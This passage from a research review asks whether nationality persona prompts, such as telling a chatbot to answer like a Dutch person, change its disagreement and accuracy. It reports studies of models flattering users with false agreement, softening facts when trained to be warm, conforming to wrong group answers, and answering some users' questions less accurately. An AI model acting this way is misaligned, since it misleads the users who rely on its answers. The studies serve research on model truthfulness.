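| Discrimination (higher is better) | 0.0205 | 0.0126 |
| Miscalibration (lower is better) | 0.0289 | 0.0141 |
| Average score (lower is better) | 0.2258 | 0.2204 |

The Chinese respondents were about twice as badly calibrated as the Americans, but better at telling which of their own answers were right. These differences nearly cancelled out, and overall accuracy did not differ significantly among the three countries.

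Yates and colleagues think discrimination is a more valuable skill than calibration, because people can sometimes fix bad calibration by adjusting the numbers. When the Chinese respondents said they were 100% sure, they were right about 83% of the time, so a listener who knew this could treat their 100% as about 83%. This kind of adjustment doesn't help when a speaker sounds equally sure of what they know and what they are guessing. Similarly, a persona that made all of a chatbot's answers sound more certain wouldn't help users work out which ones to trust.

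The differences between groups didn't match how direct their cultures are. Japanese and American respondents didn't differ reliably on any measure. Chinese respondents differed from both, although people who use Hall's scheme usually group China and Japan together as high-context cultures.

This study has several limitations. The Chinese respondents were mainly psychology students, plus a few of their teachers, taking a course on judgment. The researchers also couldn't rule out that people in different countries hold similar beliefs but use the probability scale differently. And writing a number on an answer sheet isn't the same as speaking to another person, so someone who writes 60% may still say "definitely" to their boss.

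When the researchers asked about quantities instead, such as the area of Australia, the Chinese respondents were again more overconfident than the Americans. Respondents gave ranges that should have missed the true value only 2% of the time, but the Chinese ranges missed more than half the time and the American ones almost half, so neither group would be a good example of calibrated speech.

Later studies haven't produced a simple ranking of countries. In *Overconfidence Across Cultures*, Moore, Dev and Goncharova (2018) describe the earlier findings as conflicting. They measured three kinds of overconfidence separately: overestimating one's own performance, ranking oneself too high among others, and being too sure that one's beliefs are accurate. A country can do well on one and badly on another. Yates and colleagues mention an older experiment on the second kind, in which 93% of American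 drivers thought they were more skillful than the typical driver in the room, compared with 69% of Swedes.

Even within one group of people, confidence can depend on the language they use. *Culture and Probability Judgment Accuracy* randomly assigned 195 bilingual Mexican Americans to answer in English or Spanish, and found the same kind of difference in accuracy between the two languages that others had found between cultures.

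### From a national average to a single person

Suppose future studies did find that direct countries are more honest. It still wouldn't follow that direct *people* are more honest. Statisticians call this mistake the ecological fallacy: inferring how two traits go together in individuals from how they go together in group averages. Here is an invented example with 100 people in each country:

| | Honest plain speakers | Honest tactful speakers | Honest people overall |
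|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 48 of 80 (60%) | 16 of 20 (80%) | 64% |
| Country B | 6 of 20 (30%) | 40 of 80 (50%) | 46% |

Country A has more plain speakers and more honest people than Country B, but in both countries the tactful people are more honest than the plain ones. Comparing only the two countries' averages would wrongly suggest that plainness goes with honesty. Something else, perhaps better courts or less corruption, makes everyone in Country A more honest. A model that copied only Country A's plain speech would miss whatever makes people there more honest.

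Bond and Smith's result is open to this mistake because they gave every participant in a country the same individualism score instead of measuring each person's own values. They also cite a questionnaire study in which Japanese students reported conforming less than American students did, although Japan is the more collectivist country.

A country's average is also a poor guide to what any one person will report. In the die experiment, students from countries with less rule-breaking than the world average claimed 3.17 units on average, and students from the other countries claimed 3.53. The gap is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the two groups overlap almost completely. If you picked one student at random from each group and bet that the one from the country with more rule-breaking had claimed more, you would win only about 55% of the time, counting ties as half a win. Some of that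 overlap comes from the dice, which would make claims vary even if nobody lied.

There is some evidence that people in individualist countries are more willing to contradict a group and less likely to cheat at dice, but little evidence that either habit comes from speaking directly. Directness might still have a modest link with truthfulness that these studies were not designed to detect. For now, there is reason to expect a model asked to answer like a Dutch person to use a different tone, but the research on people gives no good reason to expect its answers to be more accurate.

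## How could a persona change whether a model disagrees?

A language model has learned about Dutch people only from text, some of it written by them and a lot of it about them. Asking the model to answer like a Dutch person changes which parts of that text it imitates. It might then disagree more often, or it might just phrase its answers more bluntly.

In the first stage of training, a model learns to predict how text continues. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that it can't do this well without modeling the people in the text. To continue a speech by Barack Obama, it has to imitate Obama, and to continue an argument on a web forum, it has to imitate everyone taking part. Later training refines one character, the helpful assistant that people talk to when they use ChatGPT or Claude. Marks and colleagues find this account useful for predicting chatbots'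 behavior, but they aren't sure how much of that behavior it explains.

The model writes its reply one word (or piece of a word) at a time. It gives every possible next word a probability based on all the text so far, then adds one of the likely ones. The instruction to answer like a Dutch person is part of that text, so it raises the probability of words that the model associates with Dutch speakers. Early words strongly affect the rest of the reply, because once it has started with "No," the most likely continuation is an objection.

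A simplified way to picture this is to treat the model as unsure which kind of speaker to imitate:

P(objection) = sum over speakers of P(speaker, given the prompt) × P(objection from that speaker)

Suppose a model imitates a mix of two speakers, a polite helper who objects to 40% of false claims and 5% of true ones, and a blunt critic who objects to 80% of false claims and 30% of true ones. If the plain assistant is 90% helper and 10% critic, it objects to 44% of false claims and 7.5% of true ones. If a Dutch prompt makes the mix half and half, those rates rise to 60% and 17.5%. These numbers are invented, and a real network has no list of separate speakers, but the example shows how imitating a more critical person can increase both correct and mistaken objections.

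A persona could affect disagreement by changing how the model words an objection, whether it objects at all, or how much it appears to know. A user might, for example, ask for help choosing a fishbowl and mention, falsely, that goldfish forget everything after three seconds.

If the Dutch persona changes only the wording, the model would also correct the claim without the persona, but it would write "Fun fact: that's actually a common misconception!" instead of "That's a myth."

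If the persona changes the decision to object, the plain assistant would recommend a bowl without correcting the false claim about goldfish memory, while the Dutch persona would point out the mistake. The plain assistant would still answer correctly if someone asked it about goldfish memory.

A persona could make the model answer as though it knew more or less than it does, or believed something else. A model playing Aristotle will say that the Sun goes around the Earth, and one playing an ordinary Dutch person might repeat the goldfish myth because ordinary people believe it.

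People who want a more truthful chatbot mainly need it to object more often when the user is wrong, without objecting more often when the user is right. A persona that suggests more knowledge could also help, but "Dutch person" doesn't suggest expertise in much besides the Netherlands.

### Do models learn which speakers to trust?

Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* that models learn to group speakers by how truthful they are. Reliable sources such as the BBC and the *New York Times* agree on many facts and write in a similar style, while conspiracy websites share other habits. A model that has learned these groups could infer from the context which kind of speaker to imitate, and answer as truthfully as that speaker would. If so, a prompt that suggests a truthful speaker might make a model more truthful on every topic.

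They tested the idea on Alpaca, an early model from Stanford University, with questions that can lead models to repeat popular misconceptions. They first trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's internal activity. The probe could predict with up to about 70% accuracy whether Alpaca's answer would be truthful before Alpaca had written any of it.

They then trained Alpaca further on truthful answers to some of the questions. On the remaining questions, its share of truthful answers rose from 39% to 74% according to an automatic judge, and from 32% to 58% according to the researchers' own ratings. Training on false answers instead lowered the automatic score to 10%, and training on ordinary trivia questions didn't help. Learning that blood type doesn't affect personality shouldn't teach a model anything about the climate, so Joshi and colleagues concluded that the truthful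 answers had made Alpaca imitate a more truthful kind of speaker.

Joshi and colleagues note that many of the questions contain a false assumption and that "no" is often the correct answer, so Alpaca may have improved partly by learning to object. On a different set of misconceptions, its truthful answers rose only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error. A Dutch prompt could raise the score on the original questions in the same way, without making the model any better at telling true claims from false ones.

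Joshi and colleagues also trained a tiny network on made-up arithmetic in which each operation had a right and a wrong meaning. Some speakers in the training data mostly used the right one and others mostly used the wrong one. When the network was about to answer as a particular speaker, probes could read both answers from its internal activity. It had apparently computed both and then produced the one that fit the speaker. If large models do the same, a persona can only bring out a correct answer that the model already has. The toy setup made this easier, though, because it named each speaker explicitly and both answers were equally simple to compute.

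Researchers still use the hypothesis, and *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) builds on it. But Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, give reason to doubt that a persona prompt changes much inside the model. They had the model Llama 3.3 70B play ten historical figures, including Darwin, and five generic characters from past eras. With only a prompt, it stayed in character every time they asked about details such as its name and birthplace. But probes for truth still placed the characters' mistaken beliefs, such as Darwin's belief that an invisible "aether" carries light, close to other false statements.

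The model also gave these beliefs up easily. Sturgeon and colleagues attributed a false belief to it and then challenged it with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." Even after extra training on 300 in-character answers, the model stood by false beliefs from the character's time in only 14% of cases, compared with 65% for true ones. With a prompt alone, it was even less committed to the false beliefs. It often took back the belief without dropping the character. A more thorough kind of character training raised the rate for false beliefs from 14% to 62%, so training can have effects that a prompt doesn't.

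A Dutch persona probably won't damage the model's knowledge of the facts, but it probably won't improve it either. This is uncertain because Sturgeon and colleagues warn that their probes may partly measure how plausible a statement sounds, and because a nationality is a much vaguer persona than Darwin.

### Agreeable and disagreeable characters

If a persona affects whether a model objects, the character's personality ought to matter. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai, 2026) tested this with 275 invented characters, ranging from a private equity partner who strips the assets of struggling factories to a monk who prays all day for an end to suffering. Thirteen small models each rated every character on a 40-item questionnaire about trust, altruism, cooperation and sympathy. This gave each character a score for agreeableness, the tendency to be considerate and avoid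 conflict.

The models then played the characters while responding to 4,950 prompts on 33 topics. In each prompt, a user gives an opinion and asks for agreement. For example, one user thinks schools should abolish grades, and another thinks people who discuss their mental health at work just want attention. The model had to state its position, which the researchers scored as 1 for agreement, 0 for disagreement, and 0.5 for partial agreement or disagreement. They also ran the same prompts without a persona.

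In nine of the 13 models, more agreeable characters agreed with users more. The correlation was as high as 0.87. This table gives the average agreement scores as percentages, with each model's characters split into a less agreeable and a more agreeable half:

| Model | Correlation | No persona | Less agreeable half | More agreeable half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.87 | 36 | 1 | 9 |
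| OLMo 3 7B | 0.85 | 12 | 3 | 9 |
| Granite 3.3 2B | 0.80 | 17 | 1 | 6 |
| Phi-4 Mini | 0.68 | 36 | 11 | 17 |
| LFM2 2.6B | 0.64 | 32 | 14 | 21 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.57 | 46 | 25 | 33 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 0.42 | 41 | 15 | 20 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.40 | 40 | 30 | 34 |
| MiniCPM4 8B | 0.22 | 48 | 39 | 42 |
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 0.01 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemma 3 1B | −0.20 | 37 | 62 | 57 |
| Yi 6B | −0.29 | 51 | 54 | 54 |
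| GPT-OSS 20B | −0.48 | 39 | 41 | 40 |

Surprisingly, playing almost any character made Llama 3.1 8B much less likely to agree with users. It scored 36% as a plain assistant (the "no persona" column), but only 9% with the more agreeable characters and 1% with the less agreeable ones. Playing a character at all mattered more than the character's personality. In all nine models with the expected correlation, even the more agreeable half of the characters agreed with users less than the plain assistant did.

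Shah and colleagues suggest that a specific persona anchors a model's behavior. A character's opinions may also affect whether the model disagrees. One of the 275 characters was a drug company executive who defends high prices, and he will reject many users' views because of his beliefs, even if he is agreeable. The characters differed in their jobs and beliefs as well as their agreeableness, so the correlations may not be due to agreeableness alone.

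A test of a nationality prompt should therefore compare it with other personas as well as with the plain assistant. If Llama 3.1 8B agrees less when it plays a Dutch person, the reason may only be that it is playing a persona. Asking it to play a Belgian, a Japanese person or just "a person" might have the same effect.

The largest model, GPT-OSS 20B, showed the opposite pattern, with more agreeable characters agreeing less. Shah and colleagues think larger models may be less affected by personality. One model is weak evidence for that, and its two groups of characters differed by only about 1.5 points. All 13 models are also far smaller than the ones behind popular chatbots.

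Despite the paper's title, the experiment measured disagreement rather than truth. It used matters of opinion, such as whether schools should abolish grades, and a model that disagreed with everything would get the best possible score. The results show that a persona can change whether a model objects to opinions, but a model with the same persona might still not object to a false factual claim, such as one about goldfish.

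### Warmth, coldness and accuracy

The advice about coughing during a heart attack came from an experiment in which researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute measured factual errors. They collected 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and told GPT-4o to rewrite them in a warmer style without changing the meaning or the facts. They then trained five models on the rewritten replies and tested the models on trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical exam questions.

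The original models got between 4% and 35% of answers wrong, depending on the task. The warm versions did worse on all four:

| Task | Extra errors in warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Medical questions | 8.6 |
| Common misconceptions | 8.4 |
| Conspiracy theories | 5.4 |
| Trivia | 4.9 |

The gap averaged 7.4 points. It grew to 11 points when users stated a false belief and to almost 12 when they said they were sad, but shrank to about 5 when they deferred to the model. Brown and Levinson's formula would predict something similar in people, who need less tact with listeners who look up to them.

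The new training data didn't teach the models any false facts. The Oxford researchers suggest that people often soften the truth when they are being kind, so a model that imitates kind people may also learn to soften the truth. The human ratings that reward agreement may also have rewarded warmth.

To check that retraining itself wasn't the cause, they trained three of the models on replies rewritten to be direct, concise and emotionally neutral, which is close to what people want from a Dutch persona. The results of this cold training ranged from 3 points more errors to 13 points fewer. Two of the models stayed close to their original accuracy and one improved slightly. Cold training therefore didn't consistently reduce errors, even though warm training consistently increased them. A Dutch prompt might help a chatbot that is too warm, but there is less reason to expect it to help a neutral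 one.

The researchers also tried asking for warmth in a system prompt, which is the part of the experiment most like a nationality prompt. Accuracy again tended to fall, by up to 14 points in one model when users stated false beliefs, but the effects were weaker and less consistent than with retraining. All the beliefs they added were false, so the experiment can't show whether a colder model would also reject more of users' correct beliefs.

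### Separating flattery from false agreement

Tone and accuracy moved together in the Oxford experiment, but one can change without the other. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) looked inside models for three behaviors: agreeing with a user who is wrong, agreeing with a user who is right, and praising the user. In a typical example, the user believes that 18 − 12 is 5. The researchers used only questions the model could answer correctly on its own, so they wouldn't mistake ignorance for sycophancy.

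As a network processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers. For each behavior, the researchers averaged these lists over replies that showed it and over replies that didn't, and took the difference:

direction = average with the behavior − average without it

Adding a multiple of this direction to the network's activity as it writes should produce more of the behavior, and subtracting it should produce less.

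In the early layers of the model Qwen3-30B, the directions for agreeing with a wrong user and agreeing with a right user were almost the same. Their similarity was 0.99, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. By layer 25 it had fallen to 0.07. The direction for praise was almost unrelated to either at every layer. Changing one behavior had little effect on the other two, and the same pattern appeared in other models.

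In principle, then, developers could reduce a model's false agreement without making it contradict users who are right, which is what people want from a Dutch prompt. They could also remove only the praise, which would make the model sound more candid while it agreed falsely as often as before. But Vennemeyer and colleagues got this precision by changing the network's activity directly, and a prompt may well change several behaviors at once.

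In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) used the same technique with characters. They took directions that earlier researchers had extracted from models playing a skeptic, a judge and a devil's advocate, and added them to two models. All three directions reduced agreement with users' philosophical opinions. In Gemma 2 27B, the skeptic direction lowered the rate of agreement by 9.6 percentage points, slightly more than a direction designed to reduce sycophancy did.

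They then checked whether the other model, Qwen 3 32B, also became contrary about facts. With the skeptic or judge direction, it still judged all eight true claims and all eight false claims correctly, though it opened at least one correction with "I must respectfully disagree". This is encouraging, but 16 claims are very few, and the unmodified model also got them all right, so there were no errors for the skeptic direction to correct.

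A role's name was also a poor predictor of its effect. Roles such as "Peacekeeper" didn't reliably make the models more agreeable. The "Contrarian" direction reduced agreement in Gemma when the researchers added it, but in Qwen only when they *subtracted* it. A Dutch persona may therefore not make a model more contrary either. Even random directions reduced Qwen's agreement on average, which is another reason to compare a Dutch persona with other personas.

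Characters can also agree with people for different reasons. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, had a model play people who agree out of warmth, to win approval or to avoid conflict. An automatic judge that saw only the text identified the type just 58% of the time, but probes of the model's internal activity separated the types perfectly. Some of the probes' accuracy could reflect differences between the prompts, though they were still 97% accurate when the pressure came from the situation and there was no persona. Two prompts could therefore reduce agreement by the same amount on one test and have quite different effects on another. The role of agreeableness is also unsettled. In preliminary results from very small models, *Sycophancy as compositions of Atomic Psychometric Traits* (2025) reports that the sycophancy direction was most similar to the one for extraversion.

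Describing the user can also affect a model's tone and its position differently, which matters for prompts that say the user, rather than the model, is Dutch. Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, gave nine models descriptions of users that covered traits such as age, education and personality, but not nationality. The models generally became more emotionally supportive and hedged more. They challenged the user's view of the problem more often when giving personal advice, but became more open to the user's position in debates. An answer can therefore become both softer and more independent, and someone who judged it only by its tone would miss the improvement.

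### What naming a country does inside a model

Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026), in *The Culture Within*, studied how three models use information about countries. They wrote 9,261 situations based on descriptions of social norms in 75 countries. In one, a colleague in Thailand has just presented a plan with several errors, and the model has to advise someone on how to give feedback. According to the description, Thais generally avoid direct criticism, so the expected advice is to point out the errors indirectly.

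When the prompt didn't mention a country, the models' advice fitted English-speaking countries best. Naming the United States changed their internal activity less than naming any other country did, so they seem to assume an American setting by default. Naming the country raised the share of advice that matched local norms from 52% to about 75% in Qwen 3.5 27B, the best of the three models, and by 15 to 23 points in the other two. A country's name can therefore change the content of a model's advice as well as its wording. However, the advice was about customs, and the models didn't have to correct factual errors.

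The models were also easy to mislead. When the researchers added a false norm, such as the statement that Thais generally criticize others directly, matching advice fell to 43% in Qwen and below 18% in Llama and Gemma. Llama and Gemma still had the right information, however. When the researchers blocked the false sentence inside the models, Llama gave matching advice in 89% of the cases it had got right before seeing that sentence, and Gemma did so in 86%.

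How often the advice matched the real norm depended heavily on how the prompt presented the false one. If the prompt cited a guide to local customs, at most 7.5% of the advice matched the real norm. If the user added a word of doubt, that share rose to between 43% and 91%, depending on the model.

The forum prompt for ChatGPT lists Dutch norms as fact. If a model treats this list the way these models treated the false norms, it will follow the list whether or not Dutch people talk like that. The shorter prompt from Hacker News also supplies a stereotype. A tester would have to name the nationality without describing it to find out what a model itself associates with Dutch people.

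## What do nationality prompts change in a model's answers?

The experiment closest to testing a Dutch prompt is about personal advice. In *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*, Won and Hu (2026) gave eight models 600 questions about awkward situations, such as how to ask a father-in-law to stop entering the house unannounced. The models answered each question both as ordinary assistants and as native speakers of 12 languages, including Dutch, German, Swedish and Japanese.

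The questions came from Interpersonal Skills Stack Exchange, a public forum, with equal numbers about work, friends, relationships and family. The models were Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-4o, GPT-5.5 and five open models from the Gemma and Qwen families.

### Playing a Dutch speaker and writing in Dutch

The persona prompt placed the line "You are a native Dutch speaker" before the original English question, and the model answered in English. In native-language generation, the model answered a Dutch translation of the question in Dutch, and its answer was then translated into English for comparison. The baseline was the English question with no persona.

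The persona line doesn't mention directness, so a prompt that does, such as the one from Hacker News, could have a stronger effect. Native language also doesn't quite match nationality, since many Belgians speak Dutch as their first language. Every version of the prompt asked for only "the direct answer" with no explanation, so even the baseline answers were probably less padded than a chatbot's usual ones.

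A word-counting program tallied features such as hedges and positive words. GPT-4o rated each answer from 1 to 5 for directness, formality, concreteness, emotional expressiveness and attention to other people's feelings. It also rated how much practical guidance the answer contained.

In a separate task, the models chose one of three kinds of action for each situation. Confrontation meant raising the issue directly with the other person or with someone in authority. Redirection meant taking a less direct approach, such as seeking mediation or looking at the problem differently. Disengagement meant reducing or avoiding contact.

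| Condition | Confrontation | Redirection | Disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, no persona | 34.1% | 52.0% | 13.9% |
| Native-speaker persona, in English | 32.3% | 53.4% | 14.3% |
| Native-language generation | 28.8% | 57.6% | 13.5% |

Under the persona, models chose confrontation only 1.8 percentage points less often than the ordinary English model did. Won and Hu mark this difference as statistically significant in a chart but not in their full table. Models chose confrontation more often under the persona than in native-language generation, but that comparison doesn't show that personas make models more confrontational.

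The native-language answers stand out for their lower rate of confrontation. Most of the drop seems to come from reading the question in another language, which a persona prompt in English doesn't involve. When models read the translated question but had to answer in English, they chose confrontation in 30.1% of cases. Translation errors don't seem to explain the drop, because when the researchers translated the questions into the other language and back into English, the rate was 35.4%, slightly higher than the baseline.

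The situation affected the models' choices far more than the persona did. Models playing native speakers chose confrontation in 42% of cases about relationships but only 25% of cases about work. Brown and Levinson's formula would predict something like this, because a boss usually has more power over the user than a partner does.

### Results for the Germanic languages

Won and Hu also split the results into four groups of three languages each. This table shows how often models chose confrontation, which in the English baseline was 34.1%:

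| Languages | No persona, question translated and back | Persona | Native-language generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch, German, Swedish | 37.2% | 37.0% | 34.1% |
| Spanish, Italian, Portuguese | 35.3% | 33.4% | 30.7% |
| Arabic, Persian, Turkish | 36.1% | 31.5% | 27.5% |
| Japanese, Korean, Chinese | 33.0% | 28.0% | 23.0% |

The personas follow the usual stereotypes, with the Germanic speakers the most confrontational and the East Asian speakers the least. Only the Germanic personas were more confrontational than the baseline, and only by 2.9 points. Translating the questions into those languages and back, without any persona, raised the rate of confrontation by 3.1 points. The persona prompts used the original questions, so translation can't have caused their increase. Still, if slightly rewording a question has as large an effect as playing a Dutch, German or Swedish speaker, users are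 unlikely to notice the persona's effect.

The East Asian personas lowered the rate by about six points, twice as much as the Germanic ones raised it. This may be because the model's answers without a persona are already close to the ones it gives when playing a direct person. Arif and colleagues found that models assume an American setting by default, so a Dutch persona may require a smaller change than a Japanese one.

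The persona's effect also varied between models, so a Dutch prompt may not have the same effect on one chatbot as on another. Across all 12 languages, Claude Opus 4.6 chose confrontation in 38% of cases when it answered the back-translated questions without a persona and in 30% when it played a native speaker. GPT-5.5's rate rose slightly with the persona, from 35% to 37%.

### Cooler advice with less practical help

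The personas changed the style of the answers more clearly than the choice of action. The next table gives differences from the English baseline in standardized units, where 1 is roughly the typical distance between a single answer and the average:

| Feature | Dutch, German and Swedish personas | Japanese, Korean and Chinese personas |
|---|---|---|
| Attention to feelings | −0.60 | −0.55 |
| Emotional expressiveness | −0.49 | −0.48 |
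| Hedging words | −0.16 | −0.17 |
| Positive tone | +0.14 | +0.20 |
| Practical guidance | −0.93 | −0.98 |

The Dutch persona reduced hedging and concern for feelings, but the East Asian personas changed the answers in almost the same way. These changes therefore probably come from playing a native speaker at all, not from the models' information about the Netherlands. A user who tried only the Dutch persona might attribute them to Dutch directness. Shah and colleagues similarly found that playing almost any character mattered more than the character's personality.

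An example in Won and Hu's paper shows how blunt an East Asian persona can be. A user's boyfriend responds to every criticism with "I didn't mean to", and GPT-5.5 suggests what to tell him. When it wrote in Korean, it suggested expressing hope that he wouldn't hear the feedback as an attack. When it played a Korean speaker in English, it suggested telling him that if he kept making feedback about his intentions, "we're not solving anything".

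Practical guidance covers eight things, including planning what to do, solving problems and thinking about consequences. The score for it fell by 0.98 units under the personas overall, compared with 0.54 in native-language generation. Shortening an answer would also lower its score, so the models may have said less without judging the situation any worse. The drop was small in Claude Opus 4.6 (0.15), moderate in GPT-5.5 (0.51) and large in the older GPT-4o (1.30).

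The paper's Dutch example is about financial inequality in a relationship. The smallest Gemma model, playing a Dutch speaker, wrote that "open and honest communication is key" and recommended a shared budget, spending limits and perhaps a financial adviser. None of this sounds particularly Dutch. GPT-4o gave the answer full marks for directness, but it gave the same score to the model's answer in Dutch, which paid more attention to the couple's fears and values. When the model had to choose an action, it chose confrontation when playing a Dutch speaker and redirection when answering in Dutch, so a model can choose confrontation and still give quite bland advice.

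Won and Hu checked whether their results depended on how the persona was worded. On 100 of the questions, they had two models play someone who "grew up using" the language or "currently uses" it. Both versions still led to more confrontation and less practical guidance than generating answers in the native language did. The drop in attention to feelings was weaker with "currently uses", so small changes in a persona's wording can matter. None of the versions named a country.

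They also repeated the analysis with only the most accurate translations, and the results changed little. When they had Claude Sonnet 5 rate some of the answers again, its ratings matched GPT-4o's on the direction of all five style differences between the personas and native-language generation, and of seven of the eight differences in guidance. This makes it less likely that the results are peculiar to one rater, but both raters were language models and might misjudge directness in the same way.

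The biggest limitation for judging Dutch prompts is that the experiment measured what models advise users to do to other people. One forum question asks how to talk to a wife about her unrealistic expectations. A model that tells the user to confront her counts as confrontational even though it has accepted the user's side of the story. A candid adviser might ask whether her expectations are really unrealistic, but the experiment didn't measure whether the models did this. The results therefore don't show whether a Dutch persona would correct the person it is talking to.

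### Characters under pressure

*Persona Inconstancy in Multi-Agent LLM Collaboration* (Baltaji, Hemmatian and Varshney, 2024) tested whether characters assigned a nationality keep their opinions when others disagree. GPT-3.5 played groups of five people from different countries. Each character privately answered a question from an international opinion survey, such as whether Ukraine should join the European Union within ten years. The researchers kept only characters whose answers fit their country's survey results. These characters then discussed the question and answered it privately again.

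A character that initially disagreed with the other four changed its private answer after 46% of debates, and 88% of the changed answers matched the group's conclusion. Some of this was inconsistency, because characters also changed their answers 15% of the time when the whole group had agreed from the start. The debate instructions told characters to defend their views, but this made little difference, since lone dissenters changed their answers after 51% of discussions in which the instructions asked them to collaborate. Some characters due to speak first changed their position before anyone else had spoken, when they knew only who else was taking part.

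Occasionally the characters did not keep their assigned nationality. In one debate, a Spanish character began a message with "As the French agent". Baltaji and colleagues found such slips in about one in 200 messages in collaborative discussions and much less often in debates.

GPT-3.5 clearly still conformed when given a nationality, though the model is long obsolete and the survey questions had no correct answers. Newer models conform too, at least in some settings. In *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026) asked leading models the same question many times and found that a made-up consensus still shifted their answers.

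Group membership can change how much a model conforms, even when the question has a correct answer. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) showed 12 open models the same wrong answer from seven other participants. The models adopted it in 13.3% of cases when the prompt mentioned no groups. The rate was 4.2% when the prompt put the model in "Group Blue" and the others in "Group Green", and 16.4% when it put everyone in Group Blue.

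Soffer and colleagues point out that the models were discounting outsiders rather than checking the facts. They didn't test nationalities, but a Dutch persona might disagree more with an American user for the same reason. If so, it would probably also doubt the user more when the user was right. Asking the models to reason before answering halved conformity to 6.7% in the version without groups.

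*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), another test of conformity, suggests that models sometimes act out the behavior an experiment is expected to produce. Models given a version of Asch's line task almost never followed the group's wrong answer as long as the prompt didn't name the experiment. When the prompt did name it, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B began to conform, in some cases stating the correct length and then giving the group's answer anyway. A model playing a Dutch person could instead object because its training data describes Dutch people that way.

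A persona can also have different effects in different languages. Eom and Khandwekar (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Persona Effects in LLM Negotiation*, had two copies of Gemini 3.6 Flash haggle over items such as cars, bikes and phones. Some buyers had instructions to be headstrong, which meant sticking close to their target price and conceding slowly. In Korean, these buyers reached a deal in 60% of negotiations, compared with 74% for buyers without special instructions. In English, the headstrong buyers reached a deal more often, in 34% of negotiations compared with 25%.

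Ordinary English-speaking buyers often treated their target price as a hard limit and walked away, which may explain the English result. They may have taken the instruction to concede slowly as permission to concede at all. The negotiations covered only 12 items, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Still, asking a model to play a stubborn or blunt character could make it less stubborn or blunt if it is already more so than the character.

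The effect of a persona may not last, either. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites earlier work in which models drifted from their instructions within eight rounds of conversation. This may happen because the system prompt has less influence as the conversation grows. Won and Hu asked single questions, so they didn't measure how a model with a Dutch persona behaves by the tenth message.

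### Telling the model that the user is Dutch

The suggested prompt "I am Dutch so give it to me straight" gives the model information about the user, and such information can make a model agree more, according to *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026). The researchers sent 14 models 3,298 messages that invited unjustified agreement, each written for an invented user. In some runs, they put a one-paragraph profile of that user just before the message.

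The profile raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average. Agreement is inappropriate when the user's claim, preference or self-assessment calls for correction or at least some qualification. The rate rose in all 14 models, from 0.3 points in Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 points in GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else had almost no effect, so the models weren't just reacting to the extra text. The effect was weaker when a long, unrelated conversation about science and mathematics came between the profile and the message.

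These profiles described whole people, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of saying only "I am Dutch". The rest of the suggestion, "give it to me straight", may be more useful. Without any profile, models agreed inappropriately with 34% of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement, but only 14% of messages from users who seemed open to it. The two groups sent different messages, so openness may not be the only reason for the gap, but the result suggests that users could get more pushback by asking for it, without mentioning a nationality.

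Bhattacharjee and colleagues' main measure counts it as a failure when a model accepts a claim it should have challenged, but not when it challenges a valid one, so a model can score well by objecting to everything.

Telling a model where the user comes from can also make its answers less accurate. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) put short biographies of users before questions about science and common misconceptions. The version of Claude Opus they tested answered less accurately when the biography described a highly educated user from Iran than when there was no biography. GPT-4 and Llama 3 8B showed essentially no differences between educated users from Iran, China and the United States. Poole-Dayan and colleagues didn't test Dutch users, and they thought such a large drop was unlikely for Western Europeans.

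Dutch users might still be at a disadvantage because most aren't native English speakers. *Native Design Bias* (Reusens, Borchert et al., 2024) found that models gave worse answers to non-native speakers, and that the answers got even worse when the model had this information about the user. Saying "I am Dutch" strongly suggests it. Newer models may not have this problem, but anyone testing the prompt should check whether the answers are still correct as well as whether they are franker.

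### The missing experiment

Nobody appears to have published a test that gives a model a nationality and then counts how often it corrects users' factual errors or wrongly objects to true statements.

*Exploring Changes in Nation Perception with Nationality-Assigned Personas in LLMs* (2024) examined which countries models mention when they play people from different places. With a general persona, the 20 countries mentioned most often were all Western or Asian, while models with national personas also mentioned countries in Africa and Latin America. *From Anger to Joy* (2025) compared the emotions that national personas attribute to people with data from real respondents. Both papers assigned the persona with "You are", much like a simple Dutch prompt, but neither measured correction.

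In *Mitigating Cultural Bias in LLMs via Multi-Agent Cultural Debate*, Tan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had five characters from different parts of the world discuss questions about food, festivals and manners. A Dutch woman living in Amsterdam represented the West. The discussions were meant to produce answers that didn't favor any culture, and with GPT-4o the share that automatic judges rated neutral rose from 48% to 58%. But the researchers chose questions with several acceptable answers and told the characters to look for common ground, so the Dutch character had no false claims to correct and little reason to argue.

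Shah and colleagues measured disagreement with opinions, and *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) measured how models respond to users' false statements in several languages, but neither varied the nationality assigned to the model. A new test could combine these methods with Won and Hu's by telling a model "You are a native Dutch speaker" or "You are Dutch" and then having it respond to a mix of true and false statements from users.

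## Do models agree more in some languages than in others?

One Hacker News commenter suggested running the conversation through a translator so that the model works in Dutch. This idea is easier to evaluate than a nationality prompt because several research groups have compared how readily models agree in different languages. Most found sizable differences, but the language that drew the most agreement varied from model to model, and the ranking of languages rarely matched their speakers' reputations for directness.

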